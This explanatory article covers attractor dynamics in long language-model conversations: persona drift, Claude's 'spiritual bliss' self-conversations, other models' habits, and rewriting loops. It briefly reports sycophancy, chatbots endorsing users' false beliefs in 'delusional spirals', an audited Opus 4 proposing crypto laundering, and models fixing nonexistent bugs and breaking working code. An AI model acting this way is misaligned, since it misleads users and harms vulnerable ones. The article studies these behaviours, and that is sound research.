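# Attractor dynamics in long conversations with language models

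## How a conversation becomes a feedback loop

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that take turns with a partner, usually a person and sometimes another model. Over a long conversation, a chatbot's tone, stated opinions, recurring themes and even the character it presents can change. Some of these changes have no consistent direction, but others seem to lead to the same behaviour from very different starting points. Researchers call that behaviour an *attractor*, a term borrowed from the mathematics of changing systems.

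Each reply a language model writes becomes part of the input for its next reply, and its partner responds to it too. This makes the conversation a feedback loop, which can turn a faint tendency into a strong one or weaken it until it disappears.

### What the model receives at each turn

A turn is one message by one party. Before the model writes a turn, the software around it assembles a single text, the *context*, which normally contains the developer's instructions and the whole conversation so far, including the model's own replies, with each message labeled by author. The model itself keeps nothing from one turn to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers, describes the connection to the company's Claude models as stateless, which means that the programmer sends the full history with every new message. OpenAI's *conversation state* guide describes the same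 method, in which the programmer appends the model's last output to the next request. Both companies will also store the transcript for the programmer, but the old messages still go into the context, and OpenAI still charges for them as input.

Only the label marks a reply as the model's own. Programmers may write an assistant message themselves and put it in the history, according to Anthropic's guide. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) replaced the earlier replies in some conversations with random filler text. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 apologised for the filler as if it had written it, and called it "unrelated garbage text".

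### Why earlier replies act as evidence

People who have been sarcastic for ten lines are usually sarcastic on the eleventh, and a program that learned to predict human text will have picked up that regularity. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, put the point in the form of Bayes' rule. Let c be some character in whose voice the model could continue, c′ every alternative, and x the conversation so far. Then

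log [p(c|x) / p(c′|x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

The left side is the log odds of c given the conversation. The first term on the right is the log odds of c after training, and the second is the evidence from the conversation, which grows with each exchange. If training leaves the odds of an unpleasant character at 1 to 1,000, and each exchange in that character's voice doubles them, the probability of that character is about 3% after five exchanges, 51% after ten, and 97% after fifteen.

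Bigelow and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, followed this pattern, changing slowly at first, then suddenly, then levelling off. They filled its context with up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant answered yes-or-no questions as, for example, a narcissist or a psychopath would. Each new exchange had somewhat less effect than the one before. With an adjustment for this, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour in conditions not used to fit the formula.

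The experimenters wrote those exchanges, though. In an ordinary conversation the model writes half of the evidence itself, so one odd reply can make another more likely. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 continue 150 real conversations, and a second model flagged 14% of the replies for wrongly carrying something over from earlier ones, such as a setting from one piece of code that didn't belong in another. They retested 96 of the flagged cases with the earlier replies replaced by filler of the same length, and the problem disappeared in all of them. This rules out length alone as the cause, but filler contains nothing to carry over, so the test is little help in estimating the size of the effect.

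Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, measured more directly how much a model's earlier replies affect its later ones. They took conversations in which a user reveals a task bit by bit, replayed the user's messages, and replaced every earlier reply by the model with the word "Acknowledged". Averaged over five models and six kinds of task, scores rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also picked 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when it got the whole task at once, and replaced one reply at a time. In 64% of these, at least one replacement improved the result, although most replacements changed nothing. Some of these improvements are luck, since each rerun is another chance to do better, but a control on one of the models still found a gain beyond ordinary rerunning. This suggests that only a few replies have much influence on what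 follows.

### Post-training, the assistant character and sycophancy

The starting odds in the formula come from training, which has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text of every kind. Post-training then teaches it to behave as an assistant. According to *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), post-training usually includes practice on curated conversations, rewards based on human ratings, and training against a written specification of how the model should behave.

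In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe a chatbot as writing the next line for a character called "the Assistant", much as a novelist writes dialogue for a hero. On their account, pre-training teaches the model many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them. They are unsure how complete this picture is. Lu and colleagues add that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant. *Persona drift* is movement away from the Assistant, or from another character that a developer or user has told the model to play.

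Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its partner beyond what the facts warrant. A popular definition, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits to Sharma and colleagues, is narrower and covers answers that match the user's beliefs rather than the truth. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) specify that the agreement must be *inappropriate*, because agreeing with a correct claim is not a fault. They found that, across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. In a long conversation, the user unintentionally supplies something like that profile, and the model's past agreement is also in the context.

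### Drift, attractors, cycles and basins

*Drift* is a gradual change in a model's behaviour over a conversation, whether or not the behaviour ever settles. The simplest way to detect it is to ask a model the same question with an empty context and again after a context has built up. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) uses this method.

An attractor is a state, or a cycle of states, that conversations reach from many starting points and return to after a small disturbance. The simplest kind is a *fixed point*, a state that the conversation reproduces exactly. A *cycle* is a series of states that the conversation repeats in order, as two chatbots might alternate between thanks and farewells. The *basin* of an attractor is the set of starting points that lead to it.

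A fixed point is an attractor only if the system returns to it after a small disturbance. A marble can rest at the bottom of a bowl or balance on top of an upturned one, but only the marble at the bottom rolls back after a nudge.

A conversation's transcript only gets longer, so it never returns to an earlier state. Researchers therefore have to pick some summary of the recent turns, such as their topic, their tone, or a list of numbers representing their meaning. A claim about an attractor is always about that summary rather than the full transcript.

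### A one-line example

Let x(t) be the strength of some tendency at turn t, for instance how effusive the replies are, and suppose that

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b

Here a is the fraction of the current level that carries over to the next turn, and b is a constant amount added every turn. In this example, b is 1 and the level starts at 0.

| Turn | a = 0.5 | a = 0.9 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
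| 10 | 2.0 | 6.5 | 15.9 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 8.8 | 57.3 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 9.9 | 1,163.9 |

To find the level at which the process stands still, set x(t+1) equal to x(t). That gives x* = b/(1 − a), which is 2 for a = 0.5 and 10 for a = 0.9. Subtracting x* from both sides of the equation gives

x(t+1) − x* = a·(x(t) − x*)

so each turn multiplies the distance from x* by a. With a = 0.5 the distance halves every turn. Start at 10 instead of 0 and the values run 10, 6, 4, 3, 2.5, down towards the same 2. With a = 0.9 the process also returns after a push, but it needs about seven turns to undo half of one. With a = 1.1 there is still a fixed point, at −10, but it is the marble on the upturned bowl: every distance grows by a tenth each turn, and the process runs away.

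At turn 5, the tendency is rising in much the same way for the two larger values of a, so someone who saw only the opening of a conversation could not tell which would stop rising. With a = 0.9, it is still climbing at turn 20. When an experiment stops, the experimenter sees only an *end state*, which may or may not be an attractor.

*Damping* is any change that makes a disturbance in the loop shrink instead of grow. In this example it means bringing a below 1, and a lower a damps more strongly. Halving b does not damp the loop. At a = 0.9 it lowers the resting level from 10 to 5, but at a = 1.1 it only delays the escalation. Setting x back to 0 once also only delays the escalation, because the climb starts over. A change by one party can be enough to damp the loop, since a over a full exchange is the product of the two parties' effects. If a person restates an idea 1.3 times as strongly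 and the model returns it at 0.9 of that strength, the product is 1.17 and the idea grows. If the model returns it at 0.7 instead, the product is 0.91 and the exchange settles, even though the person still amplifies the idea as much as before.

Bounded drift and runaway escalation differ in what stops them. Bounded drift may go a long way, but the process itself stops it. Runaway escalation continues until something outside the process stops it: the user closes the window, the context reaches its maximum length, or the replies are already as effusive as language allows. The last case can look like bounded drift, because ratings on a scale that ends at 10 will level off at 10. Runaway escalation can also lead to an attractor, if conversations get stuck at an extreme and return to it after being moved away.

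Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, give a rough idea of what *a* might be for everyday behaviours. They gave three open models long runs of questions and recorded at each turn whether a behaviour such as refusal, sycophancy or false answers was present. Their equivalent of *a* averaged 0.31, which would leave about 3% of an initial difference after three turns. For refusals it was nearly 0.6. These figures may overstate the feedback, because the questions were ordered so that neighbours resembled each other, and similar questions tend to get similar answers even without feedback. The persistence weakened when they shuffled the questions.

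### What would demonstrate an attractor

To meet the definition of an attractor, conversations that start differently, such as with a recipe, a tax question or a poem, must reach the same state and return to it after being disturbed. Researchers could disturb a conversation by abruptly changing the subject or by rewriting an earlier reply, which developers' interfaces make easy. Because models choose their words partly at random, testing either condition requires many runs, and the disturbed conversations must be compared with undisturbed copies.

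A common topic is far from enough to show a feedback loop. If every conversation opens by inviting two AI systems to talk about whatever they like, many will turn to the subject of AI, and the opening alone may explain that. To address part of this problem, Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, turn each reply in a set of debates between models into a list of numbers and subtract the average for that debate's topic. What remains reflects how the models talk more than the assigned topic. They also repeat the debates without assigned sides, in case the roles produced the pattern.

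Repetition alone does not make an attractor either. If a = −1 in the equation and b is still 1, a process that starts at 0 alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and one that starts at 3 alternates between 3 and −2. The starting value determines the cycle, and a nudge moves the process permanently to a different one. Similarly, a chatbot that gets stuck on whatever phrase it happened to use last repeats itself perfectly, but nothing has drawn it to that phrase.

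A curve that levels off is better evidence, though it too can appear without any pull towards a resting level. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) tracked how far several models' word choices differed from those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, and found that the gap stayed within bounds. They then regressed each turn's change in the gap on its current size and took the negative slopes as a sign of a restoring force. Without reminders of the task, the slopes lay between −0.96 and −1.43. In the equation above, a is 1 plus the slope, so two of their three fits without reminders put a close to zero. A series of unrelated random numbers would give the same result, since a high value is usually followed by a lower one. One fit with reminders had a slope of −2.44, which would make a −1.44 and imply swings that grow. Their data count against runaway drift in those tasks, but the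 push test is needed to show a pull towards a resting level.

### Three things the loop can produce

In persona drift, a model moves away from its trained or instructed character as the conversation goes on. In mutual escalation, a person and a chatbot strengthen each other's beliefs. The worst case is a *delusional spiral*, a long exchange in which the user's false belief grows while the chatbot endorses it. When two models talk to each other with little outside direction, they can settle into repetitive themes, as in the "spiritual bliss" conversations between copies of Claude.

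## What models do when left to talk to copies of themselves

In May 2025, Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 4, a long technical report that accompanied the new model. In one experiment, researchers connected two instances of Opus 4 and gave them an opening line such as "You have complete freedom" or "Feel free to pursue whatever you want". No person took part after that, because the researchers wanted to see what the model does when no user is steering it.

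### From philosophy to silence

In 90–100% of these self-conversations, the two copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and moved into spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji, or messages containing only blank space. The ideas came mostly from Buddhism and other Eastern traditions, and supernatural beings almost never came up. In a transcript that Anthropic calls representative, the copies begin by wondering how each of them handles uncertainty and end by exchanging folded-hands emoji and stage directions such as "[Perfect stillness]".

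Anthropic counted words and emoji in 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long. The word "consciousness" appears in every conversation, 96 times on average, and "eternal" appears in all but one. Emoji use varies much more, and the long runs of symbols come from a smaller group of conversations. The most common emoji appears in 65.5% of the conversations and the folded hands emoji in 42.5%. The spiral emoji averages 15 uses per conversation, but that average is misleading because a single conversation contains 2,725 of them, about nine-tenths of the total.

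Anthropic named the pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. It also appeared in other Claude models, and according to Anthropic it emerged without intentional training for it.

### Starting from somewhere else

Anthropic's automated audits are better evidence of whether other starting points lead to the bliss state than two hundred conversations that open with nearly the same invitation. An auditor program plays the other party and gives Claude a task or role, sometimes a harmful one, to see whether it misbehaves. About 13% of the audit conversations reached the bliss state within 50 turns. In one of them, the auditor was trying to draw out dangerous behaviour, and Opus 4 began with a plan involving darknet nodes and cryptocurrency laundering. Much later it was writing short lines about a "gateless gate" and a "pathless path".

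So conversations can reach the state even from starting points very unlike it, although 87% of the audits didn't reach it in the time allowed. The auditor may also have contributed. It was a Claude model in another test in the same system card, and if it was one here too, both models could have tended toward the same state.

*Claude Finds God*, an interview in the magazine *Asterisk* with Bowman and Fish, two of the Anthropic researchers behind this work, adds some informal evidence. Bowman wrote opening instructions to encourage the "infinite backrooms" style, a genre of online Claude transcripts that mixes apocalyptic prophecy with the look of an old computer terminal, but got almost none of it and saw the bliss conversations instead. Bowman also says that a prompt can steer the copies elsewhere, but that copies given only a topic discuss it, reach a natural stopping point, express gratitude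 for the discussion, and then go on into bliss. This would mean that the basin is wide, though Bowman gives no counts.

When Anthropic let the copies of Opus 4 end the conversation, they stopped after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically hadn't reached the spiritual language, the emoji or the silence. Opus 4 seems to reach the bliss state only when it has to continue past the point where it would have stopped.

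It is also somewhat unclear which part of the sequence is the attractor. According to Bowman, very long runs go from a manic mood to a peaceful one and then to near emptiness, with many blank turns and perhaps a single candle emoji. If so, bliss is a phase that conversations pass through, and the silence after it is the better candidate for the attractor. Anthropic's account of the experiment includes no test of whether conversations return to either state after being pushed out of it.

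### Later generations of Claude

Anthropic ran a larger comparison for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Several models each held 200 conversations with themselves. Each conversation lasted 30 turns and opened with a variant of the instruction "You may act freely in this open-ended context". Anthropic then sorted the conversations by main topic and by how they ended.

The older models talked mostly about consciousness, which was the main topic in 72% of conversations between copies of Claude Sonnet 4. It was the main topic in less than 5% of conversations for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Half of the Haiku 4.5 conversations were about the conversation itself, and 46% of the Opus 4.6 conversations were about how much of the exchange was a performance. Mythos Preview most often discussed uncertainty (50% of conversations). It tended to open by asking the other copy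 what its experience was like and requesting an unrehearsed answer.

Anthropic classified 32% of conversations between copies of Opus 4.1 as ending in bliss, but none for models from the 4.5 generation onward. Conversations dwindled to exchanges of single emoji 66% of the time with Sonnet 4.6 and 57% of the time with Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview usually stayed coherent, but 55% of its conversations ended in circular talk about being unable to end the conversation.

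Opus 4.1 used an average of 1,306 emoji per conversation, or more than 40 per turn. Mythos Preview averaged 37 per conversation and Opus 4.5 averaged 0.2. The older models mostly used stars and infinity signs. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 used waving hands and thumbs-up, and Mythos Preview used handshakes, water waves and seedlings.

In one conversation, two copies of Mythos Preview began by doubting whether the satisfaction of solving a problem is real, then discussed whether those doubts were sincere, and then wrote a sonnet together. After that they said goodbye repeatedly. Anthropic saw something similar in all the models. Some pairs invented a small project at the start, but its structure faded within a few turns, and then they either tried to end the conversation or began to repeat themselves.

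### Why the 2025 and 2026 figures don't line up

The first system card reports that 90–100% of conversations turned to *consciousness*. For the spiritual ending, Anthropic gave no percentage and wrote only that "most" conversations had reached it by turn 30. The card therefore doesn't support the forum post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, which puts the 2025 share of conversations that reach bliss at about 100%. For the same reason, the two system cards can't be read as one series in which bliss falls from nearly 100% to a third and then to zero.

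The 32% in the second card is for Opus 4.1, a later model than Opus 4, and covers a narrower category, consisting of long runs of capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji. In 2025 Anthropic described blank messages and plain emoji exchanges as part of the bliss pattern, but in 2026 they were separate categories. A conversation that went through the bliss pattern and turned to blank messages before turn 30 would fit the 2025 description but might not count towards the 32%. The opening instructions also differed.

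The topic figures have the same problem. The 2025 count includes every conversation that discussed consciousness, self-awareness or the copies' existence and experience, while the 2026 count includes only those mainly about consciousness. Mythos Preview's most common topic was uncertainty, mostly about its own experience. The 2025 category would almost certainly have included that, so part of the fall from 72% to below 5% comes from the narrower category.

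Comparing end states within the 2026 experiment is much safer, because every model had the same kind of prompt, number of turns and categories. The drop in bliss from 32% of 200 conversations to none is far too large to be due to chance. Even with no bliss in 200 conversations, any one of the newer models could still have a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

Of Anthropic's more recent cards, neither the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, from June, nor the September card for Fable 5.1 has a section on self-conversations. Both instead use automated audits to score "spiritual behavior", which they define as unprompted prayer, mantras or spiritually inflected statements about the cosmos. In June the newest model's welfare-related scores, including this one, were broadly similar to those of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, and in September Anthropic found no meaningful variation between models.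 The September scores average more than 4,000 investigations per model on a scale from 1 to 10. Such an average would barely change if a few per cent of conversations ended in mantras, so it can't be compared with the 13% from 2025. It also comes from conversations in which an auditor puts the model under pressure, rather than from two copies talking without a task.

### Models from other developers

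Copies of other companies' models also settle into habits, but different ones. In February 2026, researchers outside the companies ran 30-turn conversations between copies of models from several developers, using five open-ended prompts. Copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 drew up frameworks and procedures and repeatedly revised them. In one conversation, each copy asked the other for career details to fill in a "Growth Contract". Copies of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast ended in ecstatic pseudo-scientific word salad. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 picked apart their own claims to honesty, said goodbye, and then exchanged blank messages. The fully open OLMo models had no single pattern.

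A few variations run with GPT-5.2 come closer to a test of an attractor than anything in the Claude experiments. When the opening prompt told the copies to talk about climbing, they did so for a while, then got stuck repeating the same sentence about climbing gyms' difficulty grades to each other. In another run, the instructions banned frameworks, version numbers, decision trees and similar devices. The copies began with a natural exchange about days that are busy but unsatisfying, but by turn 22 they had built a branching decision procedure for getting work done. The ban was in the context for the whole conversation, so this is stronger evidence than a return after one interruption would be. But with both the ban and the climbing topic, the copies stayed on climbing to the end in all three runs, although they discussed it like engineers tracing a fault.

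These findings come from very few conversations. If a model behaves the same way in five runs out of five, the true rate of that behavior could still be as low as 55%. Some readers objected that the five prompts share a dreamy, permissive tone ("Go wherever feels right"), and that a clinical prompt might produce different behavior. The climbing run partly addresses this objection for GPT-5.2, but not for the models that turned mystical. Another reader noticed that, from the first turn, the Opus 4.5 copies seemed to have the information that they were two AIs, although it wasn't in the stated instructions. Only one conversation ended with a copy of Opus 4.5 announcing that it had been a human all along.

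The starting point can also matter a lot. About 30 open-ended self-conversations with the older GPT-4o mostly ended in bullet points about some future technology. But when GPT-4o talked to a partner with an established mystical persona, it wrote hushed prose about stillness and sanctuary for as long as the exchange lasted. If both patterns are stable, the model has at least two basins, and an experiment that always begins with a fresh context will find only one of them.

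Another approach is to look for clusters in what a model writes after many kinds of conversation. One experiment gave DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, the 1,000 longest conversations from a public collection and, after each, prompted it to "deeply feel into" the part of itself that was most alive. Software then converted the answers into lists of numbers and grouped them. Four methods of choosing the number of groups all gave five. A simple classifier given only the original conversation predicted the answer's group with moderate success (a kappa of 0.505, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

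The five groups are kinds of answer to one question, and they provide little evidence about attractors. About a fifth of the conversations were close to pornographic, which probably explains the "sensual / embodied" group. The probe is also a leading question, and a commenter pointed out that the groups might disappear with a plainer one, such as a request to describe the current processing state. More basically, the model answered once per conversation, so the results don't show where a conversation would have gone next or whether it would have returned to the same state after being disturbed.

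### A small bias, amplified

The most popular explanation of the Claude results comes from the blogger Scott Alexander, in *The Claude Bliss Attractor*. It starts with an experiment in which someone asked ChatGPT to redraw a well-known photograph as it would look five seconds later, then repeated the request on each new picture, hundreds of times in all. By the end, everyone in the image had become a grotesque caricature of a Black person. Requests for an exact copy gave the same result. Alexander suggests that the image generator had a bias towards diversity, too slight to notice in any single picture, and that each round added a little more of it.

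On this account, Claude's equivalent is being "kind of a hippie". Anthropic trained it to be kind, open-minded and curious, and people with those traits in the training text also tend to talk about consciousness and bliss. This tendency doesn't show in an answer about flatworm genetics, but it builds up in a conversation that has no other subject.

In the one-line equation from earlier, *b* is the bias and *a* is the carry-over from one turn to the next. The tendency settles at ten times *b* if *a* is 0.9 and at a hundred times *b* if *a* is 0.99, so the explanation requires strong carry-over as well as a bias.

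Some evidence suggests that the bias was small in everyday use. Anthropic screened 250,000 conversations between early testers and a preliminary version of Opus 4, and flagged 1,787 in which the model expressed extreme happiness. About 4% of those, or roughly 70, involved joyful mutual exploration of consciousness. The total number of conversations about consciousness must be higher, because the screen only flagged conversations in which the model expressed extreme happiness.

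Clara Collier, one of the interviewers in *Claude Finds God*, raised the best objection. If each copy exaggerates what the other has just written, the conversation should get more and more manic, but it calms down. Fish agreed that simple extrapolation fails, and described distinct phases: ordinary discussion of consciousness, wilder speculation, manic bliss, and then quiet. In the equation, for any positive *a* below 1, a tendency that starts below its resting level rises towards it and never falls, so one amplified tendency can't produce a rise followed by a fall.

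Two tendencies amplified together can make a conversation build and then fade. If the copies amplify both warmth and brevity, the warmth peaks early, but each short, agreeable message gives the next one less to respond to, until the messages contain hardly any text. Anthropic saw this pattern in a different test of Mythos Preview, in which the user repeatedly wrote only "hi". After about seven turns of confused replies, the model usually began some form of entertainment, often a serialised story, and escalated it over 50 to 100 turns, with climaxes at round numbers. Then its replies shrank to one or two emoji, or to "hi". The user had contributed nothing to exaggerate, so the model's own earlier replies were enough to sustain the feedback loop.

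Amplification can explain the change between generations, since a new model with a different bias should end up somewhere else, but it could also explain almost any other end state. A proper test would measure a model's bias in single replies, use that to predict where its self-conversations will end, and only then run them. The opening turns offer a rough version of this test. Opus 4 opens with questions about consciousness and Mythos Preview with questions about uncertainty, and those are the topics that follow. But it would be hard to guess from these openings that Opus 4 will end in Sanskrit and Mythos Preview in an argument about who gets the last word.

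### Where the spiritual content comes from

Even people who accept that these conversations amplify a model's existing tendencies find the resulting subject surprising. Fish wouldn't have guessed that the conversations would turn to spirituality nearly every time, rather than to another of Claude's tendencies.

The blogger nostalgebraist's essay *The Void* argues, as Collier's co-interviewer Jake Eaton summarises it, that the AI assistant began as a science-fiction character that researchers invented for safety experiments. Nobody properly defined the character, so the model has to fill the gap with whatever human text and post-training suggest. *The bliss attractor as entropy minimum*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how this applies to the self-conversations: two copies with an empty centre talk to each other, and their spiritual talk is an attempt to describe the emptiness.

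If that explanation were complete, conversations between assistants from other companies should end in much the same way, because their characters have the same origin, but GPT-5.2 writes procedures instead. Models with better-defined characters should also show less of the effect. The disappearance of bliss in later Claude models is consistent with this, if their characters are in fact better defined. The evidence from Mythos Preview is mixed, because it no longer turns mystical but still spends half of its conversations on the open question of what it is.

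Robert Long's explanation is nearly the opposite. According to *The bliss attractor*, another LessWrong post, he traces the spiritual content to the philosophical traits that Amanda Askell of Anthropic wrote into Claude's character, even if Anthropic never intended the result. If he is right, the pattern should be mostly specific to Claude and should change when Anthropic changes the character. Both predictions fit the evidence better than the empty-centre explanation does, but they are weak tests. As Bowman points out, successive Claude models differ in pre-training, data and fine-tuning all at once, so it is hard to trace the behaviour to any single cause.

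One other candidate explanation makes a testable prediction. Bowman thinks that text about Claude in a model's training data affects how the model behaves. The 2025 card prompted a lot of writing about Claude's bliss, so models trained on that writing should be more prone to it. Later models were instead less prone to it, so either this effect is weak or something else in training outweighed it.

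### Why the conversations end in repetition

Another group of explanations concerns the form of the ending. Long, strange conversations are unlike most of what a model sees in post-training. Perhaps the assistant training has less effect there, and the model goes back to continuing whatever pattern is in its context, as it did in pre-training. This predicts verbatim loops, a fading assistant voice, and more of these problems in models with less post-training. Some early training checkpoints of OLMo do loop word for word. In the conversation where Opus 4.5 claimed to be human, it had just written the marker that opens a user's turn, as if it were continuing a transcript instead of taking part in a conversation.

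Pre-training habits may explain why conversations loop, but they don't explain what the models say when they loop. Models from different companies learn from broadly similar text, so if they were simply returning to pre-training, their conversations should end more alike, but the endings differ a lot. This explanation also fits Mythos Preview badly, since most of its conversations go in circles in fluent, self-aware prose.

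*The bliss attractor as entropy minimum* predicts that token entropy, roughly the model's uncertainty about its next word, falls steadily over the conversation. Single-emoji exchanges would fit a very low entropy. The manic phase seems harder to explain because its images and symbols grow more varied. Computing the entropy turn by turn would show whether it keeps falling through that phase.

Much of the repetition may have a more mundane cause, which is that the experiment doesn't let the models leave. When Opus 4 could end the conversation, it did so before any of the strange behaviour began. Many of the later end states look like prolonged goodbyes. Opus 4.6's favourite emoji include waves and thumbs-up, and Mythos Preview discusses its failure to stop. If this is right, the pattern recurs across generations because the models have to keep talking after the conversation is finished, and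 it varies because each model fills the remaining turns in its own style. Giving the newer models the option to end the conversation would test this directly. The main evidence against this being the full explanation comes from the audits, where Opus 4 had a task and an active partner, yet about one conversation in eight still ended in bliss.

### Whether Claude prefers these states

The last explanation is that the models move toward states they prefer. When Anthropic showed Opus 4 its own transcripts, the model described them as positive, joyous states, if it has experiences at all, and concluded that such conversations should continue. It also preferred tasks that let it choose what to do over most prescribed ones.

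However, a model can call a state joyful without steering towards it. A model that tends to agree and sound warm might approve of almost any friendly transcript. A series of small, local choices can also lead to a state that nobody would choose. When Opus 4 could leave the conversation, it did so after about seven turns, although staying would have been a direct way to show a preference for bliss.

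Preferences explain what the copies talk about better than how their conversations end. In separate tests that Anthropic summarised in September 2026, Mythos Preview chose between pairs of tasks, and those about AI introspection ranked among its favourites, which matches how it opens conversations with itself. In the conversation with the sonnet, however, one copy promises to let the next symbol be the last word. The other thanks it, "so I don't have to keep trying and failing at it", and agrees that the exchange is over, but the next message is a turtle emoji.

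## Controlled experiments with pairs of models and rewriting loops

When two copies of Claude talk for 30 turns, each reply can draw on the whole transcript, so it is hard to tell which part shaped it. Researchers get a much simpler loop by removing the partner and the history. They ask a model to rewrite a text, put only the new version and the same instruction in a fresh context, and repeat. The current text is then the entire state of the loop, like x in the one-line equation, so it is easy to check whether the loop returns to an earlier state.

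### Paraphrases that alternate

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences, then paraphrase the paraphrases, for 15 rounds. The wording usually began to alternate between two versions instead of moving steadily further from the original. In round 7, for example, GPT-4o-mini described the filibuster in the US Senate as a "safeguard" that stops 51 senators from "dominating the minority". In round 8 it replaced "safeguard" with "protection" and "dominating" with "overpowering", and in round 9 it changed both words back.

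Wang and colleagues scored this by measuring the share of characters that differed between each version and the one two rounds earlier, then subtracting the average from 1. Text that repeats exactly every two rounds scores 1. In English, Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. GPT-4o's text therefore differed by an average of 19% from the version two rounds earlier, though that average includes the early rounds, when the text was still settling.

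A text that had stopped changing would also score 1. The evidence for a cycle is that, when all the versions are compared with one another, the even-numbered ones resemble each other, as do the odd-numbered ones, and the two groups differ.

The instruction to paraphrase probably explains why the cycle has two steps. A paraphrase has to differ from its input, and the input is always a valid paraphrase of the result. Suppose A is the wording the model finds most probable and B the next most probable. Given A, the model has to write something else, so it writes B, and from B it can return to A. If this is right, ruling out one more wording should lengthen the cycle. Wang and colleagues tested this by also showing the model the previous version and asking for something different from both, and the text cycled through three versions instead of two.

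The cycle persisted even with one of four prompts picked at random each round, and with rotation among four models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. Changing 5% of the text after every round lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.73 when words were replaced with synonyms, to 0.66 when words were inserted or deleted at random, and to 0.62 when words were swapped around.

This is nearly the push test, but the edits never stop, so the text has no chance to return on its own. The edits themselves may also lower the score, unless the model undoes them. One large edit followed by several rounds with no further edits would show whether the text returns to the same pair of wordings.

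At each round the experimenters generated ten paraphrases and kept the most probable one. This makes cycles more likely than in ordinary use, because it steers the text towards wordings the model tends to produce. Keeping one of the ten at random weakened the cycle.

### When the model may leave the text alone

A model asked to edit a text, unlike one asked to paraphrase it, can return the text unchanged. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 to improve the writing of each of 50 abstracts from machine-learning papers ten times in a row. They did this at the default *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, and again at 0, where it should always pick the most probable word. At temperature 0, the model eventually returned every abstract unchanged, after 2.6 revisions on average, and at the default temperature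 it did so for 94% of them.

The average edit also shrank each round. At the default temperature, the part above a small constant level was about 40% as large as in the previous round, which corresponds to an *a* of 0.4 in the one-line equation.

An abstract could change again after reaching a fixed point. In the last round at temperature 0, the model changed four of the 50 abstracts (8%), although all of them had already come back unchanged at least once. A deterministic loop couldn't do that, so some randomness remained.

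The loop also stops at different fixed points for different abstracts, and these are close to the original text, since the first revision changed only about 6% of the characters. The paraphrasing cycles don't bring different texts to a common state either, because a sentence about the filibuster and one about the weather end in different pairs. The basin of each cycle can contain little more than texts with roughly the same meaning.

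A rewriting loop may not reach a fixed point even when the model is allowed to leave the text unchanged. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, repeatedly asked two models to find and fix bugs in short C++ programs, without showing them the earlier versions. The models could answer that there were no bugs, but often reported one anyway. In one program, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reported that the length l − k + 1 was wrong and changed it to l − k. In the next round, it reported that l − k was wrong and changed it back, with an equally confident explanation.

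Some cycles alternated between a working program and a broken one. When Gemini started from working programs and made one small edit per round at temperature 0, it broke a working program 29% of the time and repaired a broken one 6% of the time. Cycles were much less common when it rewrote the whole file. In a real conversation, the context would normally include the earlier versions, which would at least show that the model was undoing its own edit.

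### Instructions that keep a text moving

Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, ran a small DeepSeek model in two loops for 50 rounds, starting from the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations." In one loop, the model had to make the sentence slightly more fluent without changing the meaning. In the other, it had to summarise the sentence and then negate its main idea "in an abstract way". Tacheny scored the versions for similarity in meaning on a scale calibrated against human judgments, where 1 means the same meaning.

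In the fluency loop, consecutive sentences had a similarity of 0.82 to 0.95, and similarity to the original levelled off near 0.75. In the negation loop, consecutive sentences mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.6, and similarity to the original stayed mostly below 0.2. Tacheny concludes that the prompt determines whether a loop converges or wanders.

The contrast between the prompts is clear, but the evidence that the fluency loop converged is weaker. The model was still rewriting the sentence at round 50. By round 20 it had added a "shared emotional vocabulary" that the original doesn't mention, and some version of this idea remained at the end. Tacheny's software looks for stretches of similar sentences and finds five, two or one, depending on how similar the sentences have to be. At the strictest setting, the sentences within the last two stretches are less alike than those within the first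 three, whereas convergence should make them more alike.

The negation loop may also have followed a pattern that the software missed. The software only counts a stretch if consecutive sentences resemble each other, so it wouldn't detect a text that alternated between a claim and its opposite. The low similarity to the original rules out a return to the starting sentence, but not an alternation between two later ones. Each prompt was also run only once, with one model and one starting sentence, so any apparent effect of the prompt could be due to chance.

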